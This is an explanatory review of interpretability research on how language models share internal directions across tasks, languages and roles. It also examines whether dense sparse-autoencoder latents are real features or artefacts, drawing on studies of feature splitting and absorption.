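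Yang and colleagues tested the output vectors of attention heads by patching, which means copying an activation from one run of the model into another. They averaged each head's output over many prompts of one style to preserve information about the task but not about any particular answer. Then they scaled the average and inserted it into a bare prompt such as "Japan:", which doesn't specify a task. Averages from instruction prompts and from example prompts raised accuracy by similar amounts. Averages from a related task, such as naming a country's currency, did not have the same effect, even though related tasks use some of the same heads. Patching recovered 10% to 90% of the model's performance, depending on the task.

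The 73% applies only to lexical task heads, just as the overlap between wordings in GPT-2 Small and Gemma depended on the latents compared. The definition requires a word that describes the task, so it favours heads whose output is likely to be the same however the task is posed. Earlier research on function vectors, another type of task representation, found that instructions and examples rely on mostly different heads. Instructions and examples therefore each seem to have some mechanisms of their own, and the paper presents lexical task heads as only part of the mechanism.

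Prompts for the same task can also share its heads to different degrees. Prompts that led to correct answers activated more of the task's heads, and more strongly, than prompts that failed. In 14 of the 17 tasks, accuracy rose with the number of active heads or the strength of their activation as examples were added to the prompt. Scaling up the heads' output also corrected the model's answers to some of the failed prompts. A sorting method with a threshold might count a weakly active head as unused, so prompts that use the same heads at different strengths would appear to use different heads.

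### The same grammar in different languages

Translating a sentence changes nearly every token, so it is a harder test of sharing than rewording a task. In *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts*, Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues (2025) compared 23 languages in two models. Llama-3-8B's training text was more than 90% English, while Aya-23-8B was trained specifically for those 23 languages.

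For each grammatical concept, such as number, gender or tense, and each language that marks it, the team trained a linear probe on activations from layer 16. They also trained an SAE on the same layer of each model. They then estimated how much each latent influenced each probe:

influence ≈ slope of the probe's output with respect to the latent × change in the latent's value

The change is the difference between the latent's value on the sentence and its value on a reference input. The team kept the 32 most influential latents for each probe.

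Within a concept, the Jaccard overlap between languages was as high as 50%, which means that two languages shared about 21 of their 32 latents. One latent was among the most influential for gender in all 15 languages that mark it. The two models had similar amounts of overlap, so this kind of sharing does not seem to require a balanced mix of languages in training.

The SAEs have roughly 33,000 latents, so two random sets of 32 would almost never have any in common. The overlap between different concepts is a more demanding baseline, since some latents might influence every probe, and it averaged 13.9%. It was 40.6% for singular number and masculine gender, which is unsurprising because many words, such as the French pronoun "il", mark both.

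Brinkmann and colleagues then ablated latents and retested the probes. They called a latent multilingual if it was in the top 32 for at least two languages. In Llama-3-8B, ablating all the multilingual latents reduced the probes' average performance to 61%, which they describe as near chance. Ablating only the most multilingual quarter reduced it to 64%. A small number of widely shared latents therefore carried most of the information the probes used.

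The team ranked latents by both the number of languages in which they were influential and the average strength of their influence. The top quarter was therefore partly selected for strength, so wide sharing may not be why these latents matter. The SAEs may also exaggerate the sharing. They were trained on 250 million tokens of mostly English text, in which a feature specific to Turkish grammar would hardly ever occur, so they may have no latent for it.

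To test the model's own output as well as the probes, the team picked one multilingual latent per concept by hand and set it to a multiple of its highest normal value while the model translated between English, French, German and Turkish. This often changed the tense or number of the translation and rarely affected other concepts. For some concepts, changing a single latent was not enough, and some latents that strongly affected a probe seemed to affect the text less. Still, the experiment shows that one direction can control the same grammatical property in several languages.

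### Different questions from the same task

If prompts for a task have so much in common, a single direction might be enough to make the model solve that task. Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, looked for such a direction in the instruction-tuned versions of LLaMA 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. They used 25 reasoning tasks with 9,120 questions in total. Each question came with two prompts, one that asked for a chain of thought (intermediate steps before the answer) and one that asked for the answer alone.

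They built a direction for each question as follows:

1. Run the chain-of-thought prompt and record the activation at every generated token, at one late layer.
2. Copy each of these activations, one at a time, over the last activation of the direct prompt. Label it "recovering" if the model then answers correctly and "failed" if it doesn't.
3. Average the recovering activations to get c⁺ and the failed ones to get c⁻, and take the direction of c⁺ − 0.5c⁻.
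4. Run the direct prompt again, rotate its last activation to point along this direction without changing its length, and let the model generate an answer.

For the task-level test, they averaged the directions of all the questions in a task and rotated towards the average instead. Accuracy for LLaMA, in per cent, was:

| Task | Direct prompt | Chain of thought | Question's own direction | Task average |
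|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (arithmetic) | 9 | 85 | 86 | 32 |
| Multistep Arithmetic | 0 | 66 | 82 | 48 |
| Boolean Expressions | 58 | 84 | 100 | 54 |
| StrategyQA | 64 | 75 | 87 | 45 |
| Ruin Names (wordplay) | 71 | 62 | 93 | 42 |
| Mean of all 25 tasks | 46 | 69 | 85 | 46 |

In Qwen, using each question's own direction raised mean accuracy from 52% to 86%, while using the task's average direction gave 50%. With each question's own direction, both models generated about 19 tokens per question, compared with 197 and 245 with chain of thought.

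The 85% is not a fair measure of what the model can do without reasoning, because the method uses the correct answer to decide which activations count as recovering. A typical question has about 200 activations to try. If the only possible answers are "true" and "false", some of those activations will probably produce the right one even if the model hasn't solved the problem. On Boolean Expressions, LLaMA reached 100% while generating only three tokens per question, so the direction may have contained little more than the answer. When Mehrafarin and Konstas trained a separate model to predict the direction from the direct prompt alone, accuracy was no higher than with direct prompting.

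This also suggests why the task averages fail. If half the directions in a task point towards "true" and half towards "false", averaging them cancels the answer and leaves only what the questions have in common. That shared part seems to help with arithmetic. The average gained more than ten points in both models on only two tasks, GSM8K and Multistep Arithmetic, where a model does better if it starts to write out the calculation. The mean stayed at 46% because large gains on arithmetic were offset by losses elsewhere.

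The task-level test also puts the task average at a disadvantage, because a full rotation replaces the direction of the last activation and so discards whatever that activation contained about the current question. The task average can't restore this information the way a question's own direction does. Adding the average to the activation, or rotating only part of the way, would be a fairer test of whether the questions share a useful direction.

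The directions within a task are quite similar. The averages of recovering activations for two questions from the same task are about 34 degrees apart in LLaMA (cosine 0.83) and 26 degrees apart in Qwen (cosine 0.90). If every pair of questions in a large task had a cosine of 0.83, the direction of the overall average would account for about 83% of the squared length of each question's average. The remaining 17% would include everything that distinguishes one question from another.

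Small angles can make a large difference to accuracy. In LLaMA, a question's recovering and failed averages are 27 degrees apart, but rotating towards the recovering average gives a mean accuracy of 80%, compared with 9% for rotating towards the failed average.

The study did find a difference between recovering and failed activations that carries over between questions. Linear probes trained on one task could tell the two apart on new questions from the same task, with an average ROC-AUC of 0.84 in LLaMA (0.5 is chance). The average was 0.71 on other tasks with the same type of reasoning and 0.65 on tasks with a different type. Many tasks therefore share part of this difference, and closely related tasks share more of it.

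### Different occupational roles

Prompts that assign a role have even less in common. "You are a lawyer" and "you are an athlete" call for different answers, but both tell the model to answer as someone in particular. *What Roles Do System Prompts Really Assign?* (Sampedro Mazon, Yoon and Saad, 2026) studied six occupational roles in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Unlike the other studies, it split each direction into a shared part and a specific part and tested them separately.

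The team gave all six roles the same 90 questions, 15 from each role's field. For each question, they subtracted the activation under the model's default prompt from the activation under the role prompt. Each role's vector is a weighted average of these differences, and is about a tenth as long as a typical activation. The vectors are reproducible. The team extracted each one 30 times, and every extraction was closer to its own role's average than to any other role's.

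The shared direction is the average of the six role vectors. It accounts for 36% to 76% of each vector's squared length in Qwen and 65% to 84% in Llama. Part of this is automatic, because each vector contributes to the average, but the shares are well above the one sixth (17%) that six perpendicular vectors of equal length would each have.

To see which part affects behaviour, the researchers added each one to Qwen's activations at every generated token, without any role prompt. Another language model judged the answers, and an answer counted as a success if it was coherent and fully in role. Without steering, 9.3% of answers succeeded. The gains over that baseline were:

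| Vector added | Gain in success rate (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Whole role vector | +22.8 |
| Role-specific part | +16.9 |
| Shared part | +4.4 |
| Random direction | +2.4 |

The shared part had little more effect than a random direction, even though the team injected it at a size about 14% larger, on average, than the role-specific part. It gained at most 8.9 points for any role. The gains from the role-specific part varied much more, from 3.3 points for one role to 50.0 for another.

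It isn't clear what the shared direction represents. Sampedro Mazon and colleagues suggest that it is a general shift that accompanies any role, and they found that it was only weakly related to answer length. All six role prompts also replace the line in Qwen's default prompt that identifies the model, so part of the shared direction may reflect that line's absence.

The comparison of the two parts comes from one model at one sampling temperature. Llama can't serve as a check, because even its whole role vectors barely changed its answers, with a gain of 0.2 points at the same temperature. The problem is not specific to roles, since a vector for answering in French, built and injected in much the same way, worked on Qwen but failed on Llama at every strength. The larger shared part of Llama's role vectors therefore may not be the cause.

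### Why a large shared part can have a small effect

The studies' results are consistent if we separate outcomes the prompts shared from outcomes that differed between them. Instructions and examples for the same task share that task, and patching in their shared representation made the model do it. Plural sentences in French and German share plurality, and a shared latent could make a translation plural. Different questions usually have different answers, so a direction averaged over questions can't supply the right one. Similarly, a direction common to lawyers and athletes can't make a model sound like one and not the other. The length of the shared component is a poor predictor of which outcomes it can change.

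This is compatible with Shao and colleagues' finding that removing a shared subspace reduced performance on several tasks to chance. Adding a direction tests whether it is enough to produce a behaviour, while removing one tests whether the behaviour depends on it.

Suppose an activation has only two numbers. The lawyer vector is (3, 1) and the athlete vector is (3, −1). Their average is (3, 0), which accounts for 90% of the squared length of each. Later layers produce coherent text only if the first number is above 5. The text sounds like a lawyer if the second number is 1 and like an athlete if it is −1. The activation is (10, 0) without a role prompt and (13, 1) with the lawyer prompt.

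| Intervention | Activation afterwards | Output |
|---|---|---|
| None, no role prompt | (10, 0) | Coherent, no role |
| Add the shared part | (13, 0) | Coherent, no role |
| Add the lawyer-specific part | (10, 1) | Coherent, lawyer |
| Remove the shared direction under the lawyer prompt | (0, 1) | Incoherent |

Adding the shared direction changes nothing, because the first number was already high enough. Removing it ruins the output for every role, but it also takes the first number from 13 to 0, when the role prompt had raised it by only 3.

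The two shared parts in the real experiments also differ in kind. Shao and colleagues removed a set of directions, while the role study added a single vector at each layer. If we treated each role as a task, DecodeShare's centring step would remove the constant shift that a role prompt causes. The shared role direction is an average of these shifts, so the two methods could find entirely different directions in the same model.

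A direct comparison would require both adding and removing the same direction. Sampedro Mazon and colleagues added the shared role direction but did not remove it. Subtracting only the shift that a role prompt causes along this direction would show whether the model needs that shift to stay in role. Removing the activation's entire component along the direction would be a different test, since it could also damage behaviour unrelated to roles.

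## Are directions that are active on much of all text features or artefacts?

Researchers train SAEs to rebuild each activation from a few latents, so a typical latent should rarely be active. In a top-k SAE, the average activation frequency is k divided by the number of latents, or about 0.1% of tokens with k = 32 and 32,768 latents. Yet SAEs usually contain some latents that are active on 10 to 50% of tokens, at least a hundred times that average.

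These dense latents might be features, meaning the model itself represents something along their directions on a large fraction of text. They might also be artefacts of the SAE's design or training, and some researchers have added penalties to the training loss to remove them. Both can be partly true, because the model can use a direction even if the latents an SAE assigns to it are arbitrary.

### Dense solutions when k is large

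The clearest artefacts appear when an SAE is allowed many active latents per token. OpenAI's *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* tried up to k = 512 active latents on GPT-2 Small, whose residual stream holds 768 numbers per token. At k = 512, an SAE can reach a low error without finding any rare features, by learning the leading principal components and using all of them on every token. A latent can't be negative, so each principal component needs two latents, one for each sign. Covering 512 components would take 1,024 latents, each active on about half of all tokens.

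To look for such solutions, the OpenAI team measured the average activation frequency of the 768 densest latents in each SAE. Many dense latents appeared from about k = 256, and especially at k = 512. Some of this follows from k itself, since with k = 512 and 2,048 latents the average latent is active on 25% of tokens whatever it represents. But at the same point, the reconstruction error also came to depend much less on the size of the dictionary. Raising k had previously meant that ablating a latent affected fewer output tokens, but this trend reversed at k = 512. The team also found the latents noticeably harder to interpret, though only anecdotally. The latents looked easier to interpret on one automatic score, because it tests whether simple token patterns predict when a latent is active, which is easy for a latent that is active most of the time.

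Dense latents also occur at ordinary values of k, where this explanation doesn't apply. The team examined the densest latents in a range of GPT-2 Small SAEs that differed in size and training. The two densest were always the same. One was the latent for late positions described earlier, and the other was active on about 35% of tokens, more strongly towards the start of the text. A latent for the first token came third, at about 30%, and a latent for repetitive text, such as lists of dates or chess moves, was active on about 20%. Accidents of training would be unlikely to produce the same latents each time.

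The last two latents were more complicated than their labels suggest. The first-token latent usually has a value between 14.6 and 14.8 on the first token, but most of its activations are much smaller values on later tokens, which the team could not interpret and took to be interference. Each of the two latents also always seemed to have a partner that points in nearly the opposite direction and has no apparent meaning. The team conjectured that the partners cancel spurious activations and are a symptom of failed optimisation.

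### Removing the dense subspace and retraining

Sun and colleagues tested directly whether SAE training creates dense latents. They worked on layer 25, the last layer of Gemma 2 2B, a small model from Google:

1. Train a top-k SAE on the layer's activations and pick out its dense latents.
2. Remove from every activation its component in the subspace that those latents span.
3. Train a new SAE on the remainder and count its dense latents.

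As a control, they repeated steps 2 and 3 with the same number of non-dense latents. If the training procedure tended to produce dense latents from any data, both new SAEs should have had some. The one trained without the dense subspace had virtually none, while the control still had many. This held for dictionaries of 16,384 and 32,768 latents. Separately, the number of dense latents settled within about 100,000 training steps and did not fall after that.

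Dense latents therefore depend on particular directions in the activations, but this doesn't show that the model uses those directions. If activations vary a lot along some direction on most tokens, an SAE must represent it often or have a large error, even if no later layer uses it. The control also matches only the number of directions removed. Matching their energy too, as DecodeShare's controls did, would help because a set of dense latents probably accounts for far more variance than an equal number of rare ones.

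### Two latents for one line

The opposite partners in GPT-2 Small turned out to be part of a general pattern. Sun and colleagues gave each latent i an antipodality score:

sᵢ = the largest value, over all other latents j, of cos(eᵢ, eⱼ) × cos(dᵢ, dⱼ)

Here e is a latent's row in the encoder, d is its direction in the decoder, and cos is the cosine of the angle between two vectors. If another latent is nearly opposite in both the encoder and the decoder, with cosines of −0.95 and −0.98, the score is about 0.93. Two nearly identical latents would also score close to 1, but the team found none. Most latents active on more than 30% of tokens scored above 0.9. The trend also held in GPT-2 Small, at another layer of Gemma, and in both top-k and JumpReLU SAEs.

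A pair of SAE latents with opposite directions represents one signed number. Suppose a model stores a number z along a direction d. Latents can't be negative, so the SAE needs one latent for d, which is active when z is positive, and another for −d, which is active when z is negative. When z is 3, their values are 3 and 0, and when z is −2, they are 0 and 2.

*How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (Dorrell, 2026) shows that this can be the best possible solution, which argues against failed optimisation. The proof covers an SAE with a penalty on the sum of its latent values, applied to one-dimensional data x. If the penalty is weak, the SAE reproduces x almost exactly as a fixed offset b plus or minus the value of a latent. The total penalty is then proportional to the sum of the distances |x − b|, which is smallest when b is the median of x. If x is at its minimum on more than half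 of all tokens, the median equals the minimum, so no values lie below it and one latent is enough. Otherwise, values lie on both sides of the median and the SAE needs two latents.

For example, if x is 0, 0, 0, 1 and 4 on five tokens, the best offset is 0, the distances add up to 5, and one latent is enough. If x is 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, one latent is still enough with an offset of 0, but the distances add up to 10. An offset of 2 reduces the sum to 6 but requires two latents, each active on two of the five tokens.

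At most half of the values can lie on either side of a median, so neither latent of such a pair can be active on more than 50% of tokens. Dorrell points out that this limit matches the upper end of the range in Gemma. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) lists latents that are active on more than 90% of tokens, so the limit isn't universal. The proof covers a single isolated number and a penalty that top-k and JumpReLU SAEs do not have, so it may not apply to every dense latent.

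The split of a line into two latents thus comes from the SAE, even where the line itself comes from the model. This affects any method that sorts directions by counting active latents. A quantity used on every token may appear as two latents that are each active on 50% of tokens. One used on 16% of tokens may appear as two latents at 8% each, and neither would count as dense. Two prompts on opposite sides of the same line would seem not to share that direction. Merging opposite latents before counting would avoid these errors.

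### What the dense latents represent

If dense latents are features, it should be possible to find out what they represent. Sun and colleagues attempted this for every layer of Gemma 2 2B, using Gemma Scope, Google's public collection of SAEs, with 16,384 latents per layer. They defined six classes and an automatic test for each:

| Class | Test | Where it is most common |
|---|---|---|
| Position | Rank correlation stronger than 0.4 with the distance from the last full stop, the last line break or the start of the text | Before layer 10 for sentences and paragraphs, all layers for the start of the text |
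| Context-binding | More than 75% of changes in a steering experiment go in the intended direction | Middle layers |
| Nullspace | More than 0.2 of the encoder direction's length lies in ten directions that barely affect the output | Last layers |
| Alphabet | At least 90 of the 100 tokens it promotes most, or suppresses most, start with the same character | Last layer |
| Meaningful-word | Whether a token is a noun, verb, adjective or adverb predicts whether the latent is active, with a ROC-AUC above 0.75 | Early layers |
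| Principal component | Cosine above 0.75 with the first principal component | One opposite pair, in layers throughout the model |

Position latents have a fairly clear meaning. Those that track paragraphs did not respond when the researchers inserted extra line breaks as formatting, so they seem to follow actual paragraphs. It also makes sense for a model to represent position on every token, since the length of the sentence so far, for example, helps predict a full stop.

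**Nullspace latents** make up 40% of the dense latents in the last layer. The unembedding matrix turns the final activation into a score for every possible next token. These latents are named after directions that the matrix maps almost to zero, even though activations have large components along them. The tokens on which these latents are active show no obvious pattern, but one pair of latents with opposite directions closely tracks the entropy of the model's output, which is high when the model spreads its probability over many tokens.

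A direction that the unembedding matrix ignores can still affect the output, because the model first divides the activation by roughly its own length. Suppose the part that affects the scores has length 3 and the ignored part has length 4. The total length is 5, so dividing by it shrinks the first part to 3/5 = 0.6. Without the ignored part, it would be 3/3 = 1, so all differences between scores would be two thirds larger and the model would be more confident. Consistent with this, Sun and colleagues found that ablating the pair lowered the entropy, and that the effect was much weaker when they held the scaling factor fixed. However, ablating some of the other nullspace latents changed the entropy very little, so this mechanism doesn't explain the whole class.

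**Alphabet latents** make up another 20% of the dense latents in the last layer. They raise or lower the scores of tokens that begin with a particular letter. The latent for R, for example, is active on 16% of tokens, and 98 of its top 100 tokens start with that letter. The test found 114 alphabet latents, but only 21 are dense. The others include narrower latents, such as one for words starting with "br" that is active on 0.6% of tokens. If 21 latents are 20% of the dense ones, the layer has roughly a hundred dense latents, well under 1% of its dictionary.

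**Meaningful-word latents** are active mainly on words that carry meaning of their own. The researchers first tried narrower categories, such as verbs alone, but these were worse at predicting when the latents were active. Even the broad category reaches a ROC-AUC of only about 0.8 for many latents, so the label is approximate.

The last class is different because its test measures only a latent's direction. Apart from the one opposite pair, the dense latents lay mostly outside the space spanned by even the top five principal components. If SAEs simply devoted their dense latents to the directions with the most variance, many of them should lie along the top few components, so this is evidence against the PCA-like explanation at ordinary levels of sparsity.

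The first principal component may also explain most of the variance while being barely active on ordinary tokens. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, studied ten models and found that this component accounts for 70 to 99.9% of the variance in their middle layers. The cause is massive activations, very large values in a few entries of the residual stream at certain tokens, which attract attention from later positions. In Llama-3.1-8B, leaving out the first position of each text reduces the component's share from 97% to 3%.

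This component also shows how an SAE can represent a real direction with arbitrary latents. The SAE can rebuild it with a single aligned latent, or with several partly aligned ones whose other components cancel out, and the top-k rule favours neither. Delisle and Tan found between 38 and 106 partly aligned latents in each model, and these latents differed between training runs. Ablating some of them greatly increased the model's prediction error. In four models, the team removed only the part of each important latent perpendicular to the first principal component, and this caused 88 to 100% of the average damage. Most of the damage therefore came from disrupting the cancellation, so even a large ablation effect does not prove that a latent is a feature of the model.

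### Context-binding latents

Interpretability researchers usually assume that a direction means the same thing wherever it is active. Sun and colleagues found dense latents in the middle layers of Gemma that may be exceptions. Each of these latents stays active over long runs of tokens. Within one text, it tends to be active on passages about one topic, but the topic changes completely from text to text.

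Latent 7541 in layer 12 and its opposite, latent 2009, are a typical pair. In one text, 7541 is active on facts about a casino and 2009 on the search for a buyer. In another, 7541 is active on healthcare and 2009 on a press conference. When the team gave a language model five passages from one text that activate 7541, it produced explanations such as mentions of the band Greta Van Fleet, or trauma and children's mental health. When the five passages came from different texts, its explanations were vague, such as lists of related items. This difference is weak evidence by itself, because an explanation based on a single text is likely to be too specific for any latent.

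The researchers suggest that the pair works like a register, where the model stores which of the current topics is active. "Party A" and "Party B" work similarly in contracts, since each refers to a specific person within a contract but to different people across contracts. Alternatively, the latents may have a fixed meaning that is too abstract to put into words easily.

To find out whether these directions influence what the model writes, the team ran a steering experiment on each opposite pair, F1 and F2:

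1. Give the model a text of at least 400 tokens and collect the passages of five or more tokens on which F1 is active, and likewise for F2.
2. Let the model continue the text. Ask a second language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, whether the continuation is more like the F1 passages, more like the F2 passages, or unclear.
3. Generate the continuation again while steering towards F1. At each new token, remove the activation's component in the subspace of F1 and F2, then add F1 at twice the strength it had earlier in the text. Do the same for F2.
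4. Have the new continuations judged in the same way, and count how often the verdict changes and whether it changes in the intended direction.

For several pairs, more than three quarters of the changes were in the intended direction. The figure was 81.5% for a pair in layer 13 and 76.5% for one in layer 12. If steering only disturbed the text at random, we would expect about half of the changes between F1 and F2 to go each way.

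The team then compared the judgements with a second set, for which the example passages came from other texts that activate the same latents. The share of "unclear" verdicts rose sharply in all eleven of the highest-scoring pairs. Five of them and the average are shown here, in per cent:

| Layer | Latent pair | "Unclear" with examples from the same text | "Unclear" with examples from other texts |
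|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 7541 and 2009 | 4.3 | 71.1 |
| 13 | 15275 and 11449 | 2.9 | 70.4 |
| 13 | 12613 and 7655 | 2.8 | 53.1 |
| 14 | 11575 and 2411 | 4.7 | 79.8 |
| 17 | 10495 and 491 | 5.1 | 66.9 |
| | Average of all 11 pairs | 3.8 | 68.9 |

If F1 had a fixed and recognisable meaning, passages from other texts should have illustrated it about as well, and the judge should have been able to match them to the continuation. The judge could not do so in about 70% of cases, which fits the idea that F1's topic holds only within one text.

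However, unclear verdicts would probably rise somewhat even without any binding. A continuation of a text about a casino resembles other passages from that text, and is unlikely to resemble passages about a rock band or a table of sunrise times, whatever F1 does. Steering with an ordinary sparse latent of known meaning, such as one for French, would be a useful comparison. If that also led to many unclear verdicts with examples from other texts, the 70% would be weak evidence about context-binding latents in particular.

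The changes in the intended direction are stronger evidence, because both topics come from the same text and a general resemblance can't favour one over the other. But they don't rule out a fixed abstract meaning. Suppose F1 means "background information" and F2 means "current events". In the casino text, the background information is facts about the casino, so steering towards F1 would bring up those facts. The same latent would bring up something else in another text without a change in its meaning. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that this explanation is difficult to rule out.

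The measure also leaves out continuations whose verdict did not change. A pair could score 80% even if steering changed only a small fraction of verdicts, as long as most of those changes were in the right direction. The figures are therefore evidence that the directions have a specific effect, but they don't measure how strong it is.

A more direct test would change the binding by reversing the component along F1 on all the casino passages and along F2 on the passages about a buyer, then steering towards F1 as before. If the direction is a register, the continuation should now be about finding a buyer. If it has a fixed meaning, such as background information, steering should still favour the casino facts. The result would also affect whether these latents can count as monosemantic, because a register has the same function in every text but refers to something different in each.

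### What the taxonomy leaves unexplained

The six classes cover a good part of the last layer, but Sun and colleagues state that they have explained less than half of all dense latents. They also do not claim that every dense latent is meaningful. Some may be noisy mixtures of many rare features that an SAE has merged into one latent.

Alternatively, the latents may span the right subspace without lining up with the model's own directions in it. Rare features are easier to separate because each often appears without the others. Dense directions are active together on a large share of tokens, so rotated mixtures of them can reconstruct the activations about equally well, and the sparsity constraint does little to favour the original directions. Sentence and paragraph position may be an example. Latents that correlate with the distance from the last full stop also tend to correlate with the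 distance from the last line break, and the researchers suggest that some may be combinations of the two.

The class boundaries are also partly a matter of choice. The team picked cutoffs that seemed reasonable for an overview, and when a latent passed two tests, they assigned it to the class whose test they trusted more. Nearly all of this work uses one model and one SAE per layer, so the proportions may well differ for other models or SAEs.

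Comparing layers gives some support to the idea that the dense subspace as a whole is a property of the model. The researchers trained a separate SAE on each layer and, for each pair of layers, measured the angles between the subspaces spanned by latents active on more than 20% of tokens. These subspaces were similar within layers 0 to 4 and within layers 10 to 22, but changed greatly in the last few layers. Subspaces spanned by 100 randomly chosen rarer latents were almost at right angles from one layer to the next. Some of the similarity between dense subspaces is expected, because the residual stream carries earlier contents forward.

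### A linear path beside the SAE

If some of what a model represents is dense, an SAE may be the wrong tool for that part. Deng, Jin and colleagues, in *Decompose Sparsely Where You Should, Absorb Densely Where You Should Not*, a paper presented at ICML 2026, add a second path that handles it separately. The reconstruction becomes

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec + BAx

where the matrix A compresses the activation into a small number of values and B expands them again. The first two terms are the usual SAE. The new term has no sparsity constraint and no ReLU, so its values can be positive or negative and can be in use on every token.

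On layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, whose residual stream holds 2,304 numbers, a path with 24 values reduced the number of dense latents by up to 84%. For two types of SAE, the remaining latents also did better at the same sparsity on two measures of interpretability, sparse probing and targeted probe perturbation. Sparse probing tests whether a few latents are enough to predict a property of the text. Targeted probe perturbation tests whether ablating the latents for one concept affects that concept and leaves others alone.

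The 24 directions largely coincide with the top principal components and the entries of the residual stream with the largest values. Removing the component of the activations along these directions multiplied the model's next-token loss by 7.5 and reduced accuracy at classifying exam questions by subject from 98.7% to chance. Ablating 2,048 latents aligned with those subjects had almost no effect on accuracy. Removing 787 latents closely aligned with the component multiplied the loss by only 2.9, which suggests that the SAE spreads the same information over many latents.

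These removals do not show that the component carries 24 meaningful features. If it includes the massive activations that attention relies on, removing it would damage almost everything the model does. Removing the top 24 principal components multiplied the loss by only 2.8, which is puzzling because Deng and colleagues describe the two subspaces as geometrically almost identical. Either the small difference between them matters a great deal, or the two removals differ in some other way.

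A simpler version of the idea gave weaker results. Delisle and Tan removed only the first principal component from the activations, trained an SAE on the rest, and added the component back to the reconstruction. This reduced the error outside that component by 0.8% to 33.9%, depending on the model. They also had one language model write explanations of the 100 most important latents and another use the explanations to predict where those latents are active. The explanations became more accurate for GPT-2, three Pythia models and Qwen-2.5-7B, but less accurate for Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B. Sparse probing accuracy changed by less than one percentage point on average in every model. The path with 24 values improved probing on Gemma-2-2B, so that gain probably depends on more than the first principal component.

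The linear path supports the view that dense latents reflect something real in the activations. This agrees with the retraining test, in which removing the dense subspace also removed the dense latents. The loss of accuracy after removal shows that the model depends on at least part of that subspace. But the linear path weakens the case for treating each dense latent as a feature. Its 24 values have no preferred axes, because replacing A with MA and B with BM⁻¹, for any invertible matrix M, gives exactly the same reconstruction. If these values can replace most of the dense latents and make the rest of the dictionary more interpretable, the individual directions of those latents may not have mattered much. Position and alphabet latents are likely exceptions, since they passed specific tests of what they represent. Absorbing them into the linear path would hide meanings that the SAE had separated.

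## How far does the result depend on the sparse autoencoder used?

Whoever trains an SAE chooses how many latents it has and how many of them can be active per token. Both choices affect how widely each latent is used, even though the language model stays the same. Bussmann and Leask, in *Stitching SAEs of different sizes*, trained eight SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 Small. The number of latents active on a typical token barely changed as the dictionary grew, so the average latent became much rarer. Four of the eight show the trend:

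| Latents in the dictionary | Active per token | Average activation frequency |
|---|---|---|
| 768 | 35.2 | 4.6% |
| 6,144 | 43.8 | 0.71% |
| 49,152 | 42.4 | 0.086% |
| 98,304 | 43.9 | 0.045% |

The average latent in the largest SAE is active about a hundred times less often than the average latent in the smallest. A claim that most directions in a model are specific therefore means little without the SAE's dictionary size.

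### Feature splitting and composition

In feature splitting, a wider dictionary replaces one broad latent with several narrower ones. The smallest of the GPT-2 SAEs has a single latent for weekdays. The one with 49,152 latents has a separate latent for each day, and the average of their directions is close to the direction of the single weekday latent. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) reports the same effect in Claude 3 Sonnet. San Francisco has one latent in an SAE with about 1 million latents, two in an SAE with 4 million, and eleven in an SAE with 34 million.

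Suppose we test seven prompts that each mention a different day of the week. If a small dictionary has one latent for all seven days, that latent is active on every prompt and counts as broadly shared. If a larger dictionary has a separate latent for each day, each latent is active on only one prompt and counts as specific. Both results are correct, since each day has its own direction and the seven directions have a common component.

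An SAE can also produce narrow latents by combining broad ones. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, give the example of a network that represents three colours and three shapes. An SAE with six latents, one for each colour and each shape, can describe any coloured shape with two active latents. An SAE with nine latents can have one for each combination, such as "blue square", so only one needs to be active. The sparsity constraint favours the nine, even if the network represents colour and shape separately. If we tested both SAEs with one prompt per coloured shape, the smaller one's latent for blue would be active on three of the nine prompts, while the larger one would have no latent for blue and each of its latents would be active on only one prompt.

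To look for such compositions in GPT-2 Small, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE, called a meta-SAE, on the decoder directions of an SAE with 49,152 latents. The meta-SAE has 2,304 latents and uses four of them, on average, to reconstruct each direction. For example, it breaks down the direction of a latent for Albert Einstein into parts for scientists, famous people, German things and a few others. Given only the explanations of a latent's parts, a language model picked the right latent out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. The parts also resemble the latents of smaller SAEs trained directly on GPT-2 Small.

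A specific latent can thus contain broadly shared directions that don't show up in a count of active latents. But the meta-SAE explains only 55% of the variance in the latents' directions, so these shared directions leave out much of what the specific latents contain.

### Feature absorption

Splitting leaves pieces that are easy to recognise. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) describes a less visible problem, in which a broad latent remains but stops activating wherever a narrower latent represents the broad feature in its place.

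Suppose a model has one direction, s, for "starts with S" and another at right angles to it, w, for the word "short". It represents the token "short" as s + w. An SAE with a latent for each direction reconstructs this token by activating both with a value of 1, for a total penalty of 2. If the SAE instead gives the "short" latent the direction (s + w)/√2 and a value of √2, the reconstruction is still perfect, but only one latent is active and the penalty is 1.41. The "starts with S" latent must then be inactive on "short", because otherwise the reconstruction would contain s twice.

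Chanin and colleagues reproduced this with four synthetic features, one present on 25% of inputs and three on 5% each. When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four. When one of the rare features occurred only together with the common one, the latent for the common feature failed to activate on exactly the inputs that contained both. It would therefore have been active on 20% of inputs instead of 25%, even though its direction was still correct.

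The team then found a real case in layer 3 of Gemma 2 2B. One latent is active on most tokens that start with S but not on "short", although a linear probe and the model both identify that token's first letter correctly. A latent for variants of the word "short" is active instead. Its alignment with the probe is only about a fifth of the first latent's, but it is about five times as active, so it contributes a similar amount of the S direction. Ablating it strongly reduced the model's preference for the correct first letter. The effect disappeared when the researchers first removed the probe direction from the latent, so the absorbed component was responsible.

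Absorption makes a shared direction look less shared than it is. If "short" is the only word in a prompt that starts with S, the prompt counts as not using the S direction. Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones, and it became more common as SAEs got wider or sparser. Their measure probably underestimates absorption, since it only counts cases where the broad latent is completely inactive and a single other latent dominates.

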